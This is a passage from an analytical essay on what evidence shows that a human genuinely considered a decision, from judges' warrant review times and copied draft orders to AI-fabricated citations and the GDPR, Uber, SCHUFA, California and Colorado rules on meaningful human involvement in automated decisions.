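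The quoted statement does not specify the inaccuracies, so it is hard to judge how much they matter. But the judiciary's figure of 12 minutes does not contradict the study's figure of three. The study reports a median, meaning that half of the reviews took three minutes or less. The judiciary's figure appears to be a mean, the total time divided by the number of reviews. KSL NewsRadio calls the three minutes an average, which makes the two figures seem to conflict directly.

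The mean and median can differ greatly when a few values are very large. Suppose a judge's last ten reviews took 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 90 minutes, the last because the judge left the application open during dinner. The total is 120 minutes, so the mean is 12, which is longer than nine of the ten reviews. The median is 3.

The Utah study's mean review time was 22 minutes and 45 seconds before the researchers removed outliers. The longest recorded review lasted about 126 days. Removing the 17 reviews over 60 hours, out of 33,465, reduced the mean to nine minutes and three seconds but left the median unchanged. The judiciary's figure of 12 minutes lies between the two means and could come from much the same data with a different rule for excluding outliers.

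*New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes*, an earlier Salt Lake Tribune report on the same system, found the same pattern. Judges took about eight minutes on average over nearly 9,400 approved warrants, but they approved almost 60% of them in less than three minutes. Judge James Blanch told the newspaper that he usually spent five to ten minutes on an application. He and other court officials said that in the quickest approvals of long affidavits, the judge may have seen the application before, or the officer may have submitted several with the same facts.

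The median is a better guide to a typical review than the mean because forgotten files barely affect it. Neither helps much in finding nominal reviews, which are likely to be among the fastest. The mean could be 12 minutes even if one review in ten took less than a minute. To answer the study's most serious finding, the judiciary would have to publish how many reviews in its own data took less than a minute, and explain them.

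### Why time should rise with length and difficulty

Any fixed minimum reading time rests on an assumption about how long a proper review takes, which de Figueiredo and colleagues could not settle. Comparing each reviewer's own times across texts of different lengths avoids much of this problem, because fast and slow readers alike should take longer over 1,500 words than over 500.

Suppose two reviewers each receive documents of 300, 900 and 1,500 words. The first takes two, four and six minutes, and the second takes four minutes on each. Both average four minutes and would pass a two-minute minimum. But the first reviewer's times fit the formula at the start of this section, with a reading speed of 300 words a minute and one minute for other steps. The second reviewer's times don't fit any reading speed, because they don't vary with document length. Three documents are too few to prove anything,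 but the same contrast over several hundred would be hard to attribute to chance.

Review times that rise with document length are also harder to fake than a minimum time. De Figueiredo and colleagues doubt that a compulsory timer would help with warrants, because officers would wait longer while judges might read no more than before. To fake the rising times, a reviewer has to check how long each document is and wait accordingly, though a simple program could do this by counting the words. Detecting that would take finer records, such as gaze tracking.

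Review times that vary with a document's difficulty are harder to fake than times that vary with its length, because a reviewer usually has to read a document to discover that it is difficult. For example, an application with a gap in its reasoning can be shorter than a sound one, and a reviewer who slows down at the gap has probably noticed something.

There is some evidence of this in Utah. The median denial took six minutes and 54 seconds, more than twice as long as the median approval. De Figueiredo and colleagues think that judges open an application expecting to approve it, and finish quickly if everything looks normal. Judges must have spent part of the extra time writing the reason for the denial, which the system requires. Even so, a judge who read nothing would have had no reason to deny those applications instead of others. The researchers accept that the judges were not simply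 rubber-stamping, partly because the judges denied some applications and differed so much in how long they took. In one district, the slowest judges' median times were nine or ten times those of the fastest.

Review times that do not rise with document length are weaker evidence of nominal review than they may seem, because an experienced judge may go straight to the paragraph that matters and find it as quickly in a long affidavit as in a short one. Rising times do not prove that a review was genuine either. A reviewer who scrolls to the bottom without reading also takes longer on a long document, and a reviewer can read every word of the wrong material.

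The denials also leave out the most important cases, the defective applications that judges approved because they missed the defect. Someone else has to decide which applications are difficult before we can tell whether judges slow down for difficult ones in general. An auditor could ask several experienced judges to review a sample without seeing the original decisions, and record how long each review took. If the original judge spent 40 seconds both on applications that took the others ten minutes and on those that took them one minute, a difference in reading speed could not explain the identical times.

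## What the written decision shows: edits, reasons and surviving errors

The document a reviewer signed may show what the reviewer thought of the material, which review time doesn't show even when it is measured perfectly. The document can contain changes to a draft, reasons specific to the case, copied text, or mistakes that a careful reader would have removed. American appeal courts have compared signed decisions with drafts for decades, because trial judges sometimes ask the winning side's lawyers to draft the decision.

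### Judgments copied from one side's draft

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer* (1985). A woman who was turned down for a job running a city's recreation facilities sued for sex discrimination. After the trial, the judge issued a memorandum announcing that she had won and asked her lawyer to expand it into detailed findings of fact. The judge then let the city object, and the final findings differed considerably from the lawyer's draft. The Supreme Court saw no reason to doubt that the findings were the judge's own conclusions.

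In *Anderson*, the court criticised judges for copying a party's proposed findings, but held that even findings copied word for word count as the judge's own, and that an appeal court may reverse them only if they are "clearly erroneous". In *Jackson v. Missouri Pacific*, a company asked an appeal court to decide the facts afresh because the trial judge had practically copied its opponent's findings. The appeal court cited *Anderson* and refused.

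This is sensible as a rule of evidence, since someone who reads a good draft and agrees with it has nothing to change. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of genuine reviewers and 95% of nominal ones leave a draft unchanged. The likelihood ratio for an unchanged draft is then 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42, which lowers a 50% chance of genuine review to about 30%. If the drafts are good enough that 80% of genuine reviewers leave them unchanged, the chance falls only to about 46%. As AI systems get better at drafting, unchanged text therefore becomes weaker evidence that the person who signed it didn't review it.

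The Third Circuit, a federal appeal court, was less tolerant in *Bright v. Westmoreland* (2004). John Bright had sued a county and several officials after a man on probation murdered his daughter. Before Bright's response was due, the trial judge indicated he planned to dismiss the case. The defendants' lawyers sent the judge a complete opinion, which he issued almost word for word. The appeal judges held that *Anderson* applies to findings of fact and not to the opinion that explains a decision, which they called "tangible proof to the litigants that the judge actively wrestled with their claims". They sent the case back, partly because nothing in the record showed that the trial judge had done his own review.

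In the Australian cases, the person affected loses if the evidence does not settle whether the minister considered the material. In *Bright*, the lack of evidence counted against the judge. One reason to accept this is that the remedy only required the judge to consider the motions again and explain himself.

The judge defended himself when the case came back, according to Litigation and Trial's *How Closely Can Judges’ Opinions Mirror Filings* (2008). He wrote that many orders start as lawyers' work, and asked why courts accept lawyers' drafts on disk if judges may not use them. If the practice is that common, copying is weak evidence against any particular judge, but it still doesn't show that the judge thought about the case.

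### What an edit shows

The judge in *Bright* edited the draft, but his edits are poor evidence that he weighed the dispute. He tidied the grammar and style, deleted a sentence of the analysis and added a section dismissing the claims against the murderer, so he almost certainly read at least parts of the draft. However, he kept a section that dismissed Bright's state-law claims on a ground the defendants had never raised in their motions. Anyone who compared the draft with the motions would probably have noticed this.

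Some edits do not require reading. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who was told that his court filing contained invented quotations attributed to real cases. His corrected version removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases, which he could have opened and checked. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500.

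An edit is better evidence that the reviewer considered the output if they had to consult the file to make it. Correcting a date to match a hospital record requires consulting the file, but replacing "however" with "but" requires no knowledge of the case. An organisation that counts edits without looking at them will probably get more of these minor wording changes, which an AI system can also make on request.

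### Twenty-one errors and an affidavit nobody filed

A Georgia jury sentenced Lawrence Jefferson to death in 1986. A car had run over his head when he was two, and before the trial a psychologist had recommended in writing that his lawyers have him tested for brain damage, but they did not. One of them later testified that the psychologist had told him testing might be a waste of time, which the psychologist denied in a sworn statement. State judge Joseph Newton held a two-day hearing on whether the lawyers had failed Jefferson. His clerk then telephoned the state's lawyer, without telling Jefferson's side, and asked her to draft an order ruling against Jefferson. Newton changed the draft's concluding sentence, added the date and signed it.

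Jefferson's lawyers later found 21 errors in the order, including "aggravated batty" for "aggravated battery" on the first page. The order also described and rejected an affidavit from a lawyer named Michael Hauptman, but no such affidavit existed, and nobody had contacted Hauptman about the case.

In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court listed three circumstances in which it had never decided whether a judge may lawfully copy one side's draft: the judge privately asks that side to write it, the other side cannot respond, or the findings contain "internal evidence suggesting that the judge may not have read them". The Court told the lower courts to find out what had happened. Judge Newton had died in 2000. His clerk testified that he could not remember seeing the draft, although a letter in the file indicated that the state's lawyer had sent it to him.

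The federal trial judge inferred from the errors that Newton had reviewed neither the order nor the relevant evidence. The appeal court upheld that inference in *Lawrence Jefferson v. GDCP Warden*, written by Judge Marcus (2019), so the federal courts were free to decide the disputed facts themselves. They believed the psychologist, and Jefferson won a new sentencing hearing. The ruling is narrow because Jefferson had applied one day before a stricter statute took effect in 1996. Marcus expressly left open whether the same copying would matter under the newer law.

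The errors suggest much more strongly that Newton did not review the order than that he ignored the evidence. If a careful reader has a 30% chance of noticing each error, and the chances are independent, the probability of missing all 21 is 0.7²¹, or about 1 in 1,800. But the chances are not independent, because people who read for the argument tend to miss misspellings. Newton may also have noticed some errors and left them, since the draft arrived on paper and correcting "batty" meant marking or retyping the page.

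The missing affidavit is harder to explain, because anyone who looked for it in the file would have seen that it wasn't there. But Newton had sat through the hearing. He could have decided there whom to believe, then signed the document that arrived 17 months later without checking that it gave his reasons.

### AI errors in signed court orders

Two American federal judges withdrew error-filled rulings in the summer of 2025. Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Senator Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him that the order named people who were not parties, misquoted the law, and referred to statements by four individuals who appeared nowhere in the case. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had ruled on a securities lawsuit against CorMedix. A second letter from Grassley (2025) lists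 invented quotations in that opinion, some attributed to the defendants and some to earlier judgments, along with cases whose outcomes the opinion reported the wrong way round. The defendants' lawyers pointed out the errors in both lawsuits.

The judges explained themselves in letters that October. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help with drafting. Neals (2025) wrote that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of both the judge's chambers and the law school. Each judge said that the published version was an early draft that had skipped the usual checks. Both letters contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed", and the sentences around it match almost word for word. The judges wrote to the same official a day apart, so they may have worked from a shared template. The matching wording makes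 the two accounts weaker support for each other, though it does not make either untrue.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges had signed the rulings. Grassley had asked Neals to describe how the opinion was reviewed, including his own part in it, but neither judge's letter states what he himself read before publication. The errors reveal a good deal about how carefully a judge thought about the lawsuit if he read and approved the version containing them, but almost nothing if the wrong file went out by accident, as with the Florida lawyer's uncorrected draft.

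Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and his staff attach a printed copy of each case cited. This should stop citations of nonexistent cases, because staff would find nothing to print. It will not stop false descriptions of real cases unless somebody reads the printouts. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that in October 2026 an appeal court overturned another order Wingate had made against the same Mississippi law and gave the case to another judge.

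Lawyers were still citing invented cases in 2026. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a California lawyer from an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs for "inaccurate and fictitious" citations in three filings. Raw Story's *Todd Blanche reamed by Trump judge after using AI* (2026) reports that in July a judge found that a filing by the acting US attorney general cited a nonexistent case and was probably written by AI. Staff lawyers usually prepare a large department's filings, so his connection with the document is weak evidence about who wrote it or who should have caught the mistake.

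### What a surviving error proves

An obvious error in the written decision shows that nobody made the check that would have caught it, or that somebody made it badly. How much the error reveals depends on which check that was, but it does not show that the person who signed considered nothing.

| Error | Check that would have caught it | What the signer could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelling on the first page | Reading the page attentively | Followed the argument and formed a view of it |
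| People who are not parties to the case | Reading the names with some knowledge of the case | Thought about the legal question without reading this draft |
| An affidavit that nobody filed | Comparing the draft with the file | Read the whole draft closely |
| A case that does not exist | Looking up the citation | Read every word and weighed the argument |
| A real case with the wrong outcome | Reading the case | Confirmed that every cited case exists |

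Suppose a nominal reviewer misses every error, while a genuine one misses a wrong digit in a citation 90% of the time and a stranger's name among the parties 5% of the time. If the chance of genuine review was 50% beforehand, finding the wrong digit in the final decision lowers it to about 47%, and finding the stranger's name lowers it to about 5%. The false statement in *Chetcuti* was like the wrong digit, because people so often sign standard wording without checking it.

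A lawyer who cites a fabricated case in a filing has failed in a basic duty, and a court can punish that without asking what else the lawyer did. But the lawyer may have spent hours on the argument the case was supposed to support. The California lawyer's three filings are evidence of a habit of not looking cases up, and they don't show how much thought went into the rest.

An error-free decision, like an approval, is weak evidence that a human considered the AI's output. Wingate and Neals both wrote that their staff use citation-checking software that contains AI. If such tools remove invented cases before anyone reads the draft, the signed decision will contain none, even if the judge never read it.

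### Reasons that an AI system can write

The Third Circuit could treat a judge's opinion as proof of thought because writing about the details of a case normally requires knowing them. Ministers have long been an exception, since their departments write their reasons for them. AI systems can do the same for people who have no staff. A caseworker can accept a recommendation, paste the file into a chatbot and have a fluent, specific justification a minute later.

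Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of genuine reviewers give reasons specific to the case, and that only 10% of nominal reviewers used to do so. Specific reasons then had a likelihood ratio of 9 and raised the probability of genuine review from 50% to 90%. If AI makes such reasons so easy to write that 80% of nominal reviewers give them too, the ratio falls to about 1.1 and the probability rises only from 50% to 53%.

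Some reasons are still hard to produce without having considered the case. Newton's order credited the testimony of Jefferson's lawyers without explaining why. The federal judge who later believed the psychologist cited how the two men behaved as witnesses, the lack of any telephone call to the psychologist in one lawyer's billing records, and the other lawyer's conflicting testimony. An AI system with the case file could have found the billing records. It could not have learned from a written transcript how the witnesses behaved, and other people in the courtroom could have contradicted anything it invented. But many people who review AI outputs work entirely from documents that the system also has.

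Accurate and specific reasons can also hide a lack of independent judgement. Daily Journal's *The art of judging in the era of AI* describes "discretion flattening", in which an AI analysis makes one of several lawful outcomes look inevitable. The analysis contains no mistake, but the judge may not notice that there was a choice to make. Similarly, Herdagdelen and colleagues found that most of their participants justified their choices with the agent's talking points.

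In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, the Louisiana appeal judge Schlegel sees a strong argument for appeal courts to decide factual questions afresh when AI helped the trial judge answer them. He asks, "why would we ever give deference to a bot?" His main reason is that judges can explain their thinking while AI systems are opaque. This seems only to restate the difficulty, since AI systems now readily produce explanations, and a reader cannot tell whether the judge who signed one did the weighing it describes. A better justification is that an appeal court that decides afresh, much as the federal courts did for Jefferson, does not need to know whether the trial judge considered anything.

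Schlegel accepts that this would mean more work for appeal courts. It also depends on those courts knowing that a judge used AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the interim guidance for federal courts only recommends that users consider whether to disclose their AI use. Judges who disclosed it would therefore lose deference that they could have kept by not disclosing it.

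### Recording reasons before seeing the draft

A reviewer who writes down a view before seeing the output cannot have copied it from the output. The judge in *Anderson* wrote a memorandum before seeing the lawyer's draft, so anyone could compare the two, although the judge did not mean to create evidence.

A useful record is made after the reviewer has studied the file and before the reviewer sees the output, and it contains reasons as well as a result. The judge in *Bright* also announced his view before the draft existed, but he had not yet seen Bright's response, so the announcement was evidence that he had prejudged the case. Newton's request came after the hearing, but it gave the state's lawyer only the result, so it contained no reasons to compare with hers.

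Judges who draft with AI could leave a similar record in their instructions. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025) describes how to draft with AI in repeated rounds while keeping "independent, human judgment". The saved conversation serves the same purpose as the *Anderson* memorandum if the first instruction states the judge's conclusion and the evidence for it, but it is more like Newton's telephone call if that instruction only asks the tool to write an order denying the motion.

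A reviewer can fake a prior view by getting it from a second AI system. Even a genuine prior view does not show that the reviewer then examined the output, because a person can write down one answer and accept a different one without comparing them. A reviewer who changes their mind and explains which document changed it gives better evidence than one whose view matches the output from the start. The method also takes a lot of time for outputs such as long summaries, where forming a view first means doing most of the work the AI was supposed to save.

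### Questioning the reviewer

An interviewer can ask about things the written reasons leave out, such as which document supported a different result or what would have changed the decision. Someone who merely signed AI-written reasons can memorize them but will struggle with these questions. In *Tickner*, cross-examination discredited the adviser's account of discussing the submissions.

Questioning works best soon after the decision. Newton's clerk gave evidence at least 18 years after the order, when failing to remember the draft was evidence of almost nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that on the next day 85% of genuine reviewers can name a document that counted against their decision, as can 25% of those who only glanced at the file. If the chance of genuine review was 50% before questioning, naming such a document raises it to 77%, and failing to name one lowers it to 17%. If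 the figures are 30% and 20% after six months, the chance rises only to 60% or falls only to 47%.

An organisation could therefore question reviewers about a few randomly chosen decisions within a day of each decision, without warning and without the AI's output on the screen. Doing this for every case would be too expensive, but reviewers who don't know which cases will be chosen have to be ready for all of them. The questions would still not distinguish a reviewer whom the AI persuaded from one who read the file and went along with the AI anyway, because both could answer questions about the documents.

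## What AI and data-protection rules accept as proof of human involvement

Few organisations will question their reviewers at random without a reason to want the answers. Data-protection and AI laws can give them one, because several treat a decision differently if a person was really involved in making it. An organisation that can prove this involvement may avoid duties to explain the decision, offer an appeal or stop using the system. These laws try to define in advance what considering something involves, whereas the courts in earlier sections had to work it out after the event.

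### Article 22 and token involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

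Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In joint guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's national regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely" that would let an organisation escape the article by paying somebody to click "approve". They wrote that an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The regulators also told organisations to record how far people are involved, and at what stage, when they assess a system's risks.

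Authority and competence concern whether a reviewer could carry out a review, and an organisation can document them with a job description and a training record. Only the requirement to consider the data concerns whether a review occurred. A risk assessment written before the system goes live cannot be evidence that one did, because it describes only what reviewers are supposed to do.

*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), a consultant's commentary on Article 22, sets three tests for meaningful human involvement. The reviewer must be able to reach a different outcome, and must do so often enough to prove that this is a real possibility. The reviewer must also see why the system flagged this particular person, and must have the time, training and standing to disagree. Hennis expects a regulator who reads the audit trail to recognise a rubber stamp immediately,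 which is too optimistic if the trail contains only approvals.

### What Uber and Ola could not show

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud. It told the courts that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that a specialist risk team then investigated. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account permanently.

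The Amsterdam district court had accepted this account in 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated. The appeal judges found the account insufficient because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the team members had, and there was no sign that any of them had spoken to the drivers before deciding. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than a symbolic act, so the drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind the decisions.

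The two courts disagreed mainly about how much a company has to prove. Uber described a general procedure, and even an accurate description does not establish that anyone followed it in a particular case. The rule that two people must agree adds little, because both could sign without looking at the file. The investigators' notes on each driver would have been better evidence, as would the number of flagged drivers the team had cleared. A clearance rate of one in five, for example, would have been hard to explain unless the team was looking at something besides the flag.

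In the case against Ola, the court held that fraud-probability scores and deductions from drivers' earnings involved solely automated decisions. The deductions were easier to decide because the district court had already found no evidence that a person intervened before Ola deducted money for rides its system classified as invalid.

In 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and failing to tell them so. According to Hennis, the case began with a complaint involving 171 French drivers. Software temporarily blocked accounts when it detected possible fraud, and permanently deactivated some drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority says the violations have stopped. Uber is appealing, and says people are now involved in these decisions. The 2023 rulings suggest that Uber will need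 more than an organisation chart to prove this.

### When the important decision is a score

Sometimes a person at one company makes the final decision, but a score from another company largely determines it. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision about her.

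The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. Without this reading, the woman would have had a gap in her protection, because the bank that made the decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to do so.

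The ruling makes the bank employee's thinking less important. Suppose an employee reads every loan application carefully but always refuses people with low scores because bank policy requires it. The employee may understand each file, but the score still determines the result.

Reliance on a score is also easier to measure than consideration. An auditor could compare applicants just above and just below the bank's cut-off, who should be very similar in other respects. If the bank refuses 10% of those just above the line and 95% of those just below it, the score almost certainly accounts for most of the difference. High refusal rates among people with low scores would be weaker evidence, since an employee who ignored the score might also refuse many people with bad credit histories.

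### The UK and California definitions

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

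The same Act made the question less important for many companies. They can now make solely automated decisions with significant effects more freely, though stricter limits apply where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. They must inform people, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. A British company that doubts whether its reviewers actually review decisions can therefore admit that the decision is automated and provide these safeguards. This gives the company less reason to fake evidence of review, and is probably better for the person affected than a pretence of review.

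The ICO's guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act, is more specific about evidence. Reviewers must weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all available input data, and take other factors into account. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The ICO also advises organisations to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject outputs, and why.

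An organisation would struggle to prove human involvement if its software collected reasons only when staff rejected a recommendation, as Privacy International alleges of the Home Office's IPIC tool. A caseworker who read the whole file and then accepted a recommendation would have no written reasons to show that they had considered it.

California's privacy regulator received final approval for its rules on automated decisions in September 2025, as reported in PYMNTS's *California Gives Final Approval to New Regs on Use of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Businesses must follow them from 1 January 2027. The rules apply only if a technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which it does if the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out the three requirements for that involvement:

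- The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output.
- The reviewer reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Gulko, the debt-collection lawyer who approved Bock's complaint in four seconds, would have met the first and third requirements of the California test, because he understood what his screens showed and could reject a complaint. He would have failed the second, because he looked at nothing about who owned the debt. The test is strict as written, since a business must satisfy all three requirements, but it does not specify what records a business needs or how much analysis is enough.

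Passing the test also has larger consequences in California. If a business's reviewers meet it, none of these rules apply, so the business doesn't have to notify people before using such a tool or let them opt out. Businesses therefore have a strong incentive to conclude that their reviewers pass, and the people affected may never learn that a tool was used.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's rules address evidence in more detail than any of these. The state passed an AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a law usually called the ADMT Act (for "automated decision-making technology"). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. It covers important decisions about work, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care and public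 services.

A tool can fall under this Colorado law without replacing anyone. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the law applies when people use a tool's output to make, guide or assist a decision and the output "materially influences" the result, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The statute excludes some technologies, including tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review.

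The exclusion for summaries is hard to justify as a matter of evidence, because a summary can change a decision without recommending anything. In *McQueen*, the minister knew the case only through his department's summary, and omitting the strongest argument from it could have changed his decision. Colorado's law covers a tool that scores job applicants but may not cover one that condenses each application to three lines, even though a recruiter who reads only those lines relies on the tool just as heavily.

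In August, the Colorado attorney general's office was still undecided about how to prove material influence. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) invited comments on the question, and the draft offered two alternative standards. Both presumed influence unless the organisation could rebut the presumption, but according to the law firm blog Byte Back (2026), the second made rebuttal easier.

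The attorney general adopted the final version on 19 November 2026. A commentary for recruiters by Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes its main provisions. Rule 6.2 applies to outputs such as a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person. If someone at the organisation reviews such an output "before or during the decision-making process", the rule presumes that it materially influenced the decision. The organisation can then try to rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided:

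- They independently examined "substantial information" besides the tool's output.
- They had a reasonable amount of time for this.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review.
- They had expertise in the subject.
- The organisation made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

The rules apply the presumption even to a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score, because the manager saw the score while deciding. The manager can probably rebut the presumption, but only with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

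### What the rebuttal evidence can prove

Time, authority and expertise are evidence that the manager had the opportunity to conduct an independent review. If the manager lacked any of them, the review probably did not happen, but a manager with all three can still pick the top name without reviewing anything. The rule on time works much like Bromberg's approach in the second *Chetcuti* case, where too little time could rule out consideration but enough time could not establish it. Colorado sensibly does not specify a number of minutes, because the time needed depends heavily on what the reviewer has to read.

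The independent review is the only item that directly concerns what the manager did. Good evidence of it would be interview notes and work-sample marks that the manager wrote before the score appeared. Notes written afterwards are weaker evidence, since an AI system can produce them from the candidate's file.

Evidence of human involvement has to cover the people whose outcomes the AI system decided. Suppose software ranks 300 job applications for a recruiter, each with a 600-word CV. Reading them all at 238 words a minute would take about 12 hours and 36 minutes. The recruiter has five hours, reads the top 50 carefully, interviews ten people and hires one. The employer can prove a thorough, independent review of the person it hired, but it has no such evidence for the 250 applicants whose CVs nobody opened. The ranking decided their applications, and they are among the people most likely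 to complain.

A departure from the software's output is the strongest evidence when it occurs in the contested decision itself. If the software recommended a candidate and the manager rejected them, the manager can hardly have been following the software. Departures in other cases are weaker evidence, especially when the manager has made many decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a manager who reviews independently departs from the score in 10% of decisions and a manager who doesn't departs in 1%, by accident or for show. Over 20 decisions, the chance of at least one departure is about 88% for the first manager and 18% for the second. Finding at least one therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 4.8 and raises a 50% chance of independent review to 83%. Over 300 decisions, both managers will almost certainly have departed at least once, so the same finding raises the 50% chance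 only to about 51%. Because a large employer can nearly always find an example, it should have to give the rate of departures.

Someone can do everything on Colorado's list and still be influenced by the AI's output. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, the participants worked with the data, knew the field and had the final say, but they usually chose whichever option the AI agent favoured. An employer with staff like these could collect a good deal of accurate evidence that they had reviewed the matter independently, even if the output had a large effect on the decision.

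Colorado's presumption therefore makes sense even for careful reviewers. An employer that wants to keep the score from affecting the decision would do better to hide it until the manager has written down a choice. If the manager is then allowed to change it, the record will contain both choices, so anyone can see how often the score changed the decision.

### Disclosure and a second review

If a covered tool materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organisation must send them an explanation within 30 days. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required this explanation to describe the role of any human reviewer as well as that of the tool. In one example, an apartment building tells an applicant that software produced a score for setting security deposits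 and that an employee reviewed the score and the data behind it.

The applicant can challenge a statement like this. In *Bock*, the law firm lost because its signature implied a lawyer's review that had not taken place. An organisation takes a similar risk if it tells rejected applicants that an employee reviewed their scores when its own software shows that nobody opened them.

The person can also ask for a human to review the decision. Staney reports that the organisation must confirm the request within 10 days and finish within 45, and that AI "may not assist" in that review. A second review avoids having to prove what the first reviewer thought, much as an appeal court does when it decides the facts afresh. But the second reviewer may know what the first decided and simply confirm it, and an organisation would struggle to prove that a reviewer working from home had not consulted a chatbot.

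Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, asked the attorney general in October to provide for records of what human reviewers actually considered. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises the proposal. Employers who want to rebut the presumption will need such records even if the rules don't require them, because few managers will remember a particular applicant months later.

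### Whether Colorado can enforce the rules

The rules are largely unenforceable for now. The AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the US government joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April 2026, at the request of both xAI and Colorado, a federal magistrate judge barred the attorney general from starting any investigation or other enforcement under that law until the court resolves xAI's request for an injunction (Chung, 2026, *Minute Order*). The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, including the ADMT Act.

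Under the order, the attorney general could not pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on the injunction, even after enforcement begins. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) likewise described such violations as protected from penalties and investigation. An employer that ignores the rules on 1 January 2027 may therefore never be penalized for it.

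xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to file its request. If 19 November counts as the date of final adoption, the deadline is 17 December. But Staney wrote on 3 December that the rules, though adopted, were not yet final, so the period may not have started.

Even without the court order, enforcement would be fairly lenient. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and organisations have 60 days to correct a violation. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and does not define those terms. The Chamber wanted at least a year to comply, and asked the office to narrow the presumption to match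 the statute more closely.

### Who has to prove what, and about which decision

| | What the organisation needs to show | Who bears the onus | What the evidence has to be about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Involvement by someone able to change the decision, who considers the relevant data | In the Uber appeal, the company had to substantiate its claim | The contested decision, or under SCHUFA the usual effect of a score |
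| UK | Meaningful involvement, taking account of profiling | The organisation has a general duty to demonstrate compliance | "The taking of the decision" |
| California | A reviewer who understands the output, analyses it with other information and has authority | The definition contains no presumption | Each significant decision |
| Colorado | Independent review of other substantial information, with supporting evidence | The organisation, once someone has reviewed the output | The person who made the decision |

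In Australian judicial review, a person challenging a decision must prove that nobody considered it. Colorado explicitly reverses this burden. The Amsterdam appeal court reached a similar result without a formal presumption, by refusing to accept Uber's description of its own procedure.

Requiring the organisation to prove human involvement is fairer in one respect, because it controls the records and the applicant usually has only a rejection letter. But it also means that a careful reviewer who kept no notes is treated like a careless one. How much that matters depends on the consequences for the organisation. In Colorado, an employer that fails to rebut the presumption has to give notices, explain rejections and offer a second review. The failure does not establish that the employer discriminated against anyone or reverse the decision, so a mistaken finding about what a manager was thinking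 has modest consequences. Under Article 22, a mistaken finding can be far more serious, since it may make the decision itself unlawful, and Uber's fine was nearly €825 million.

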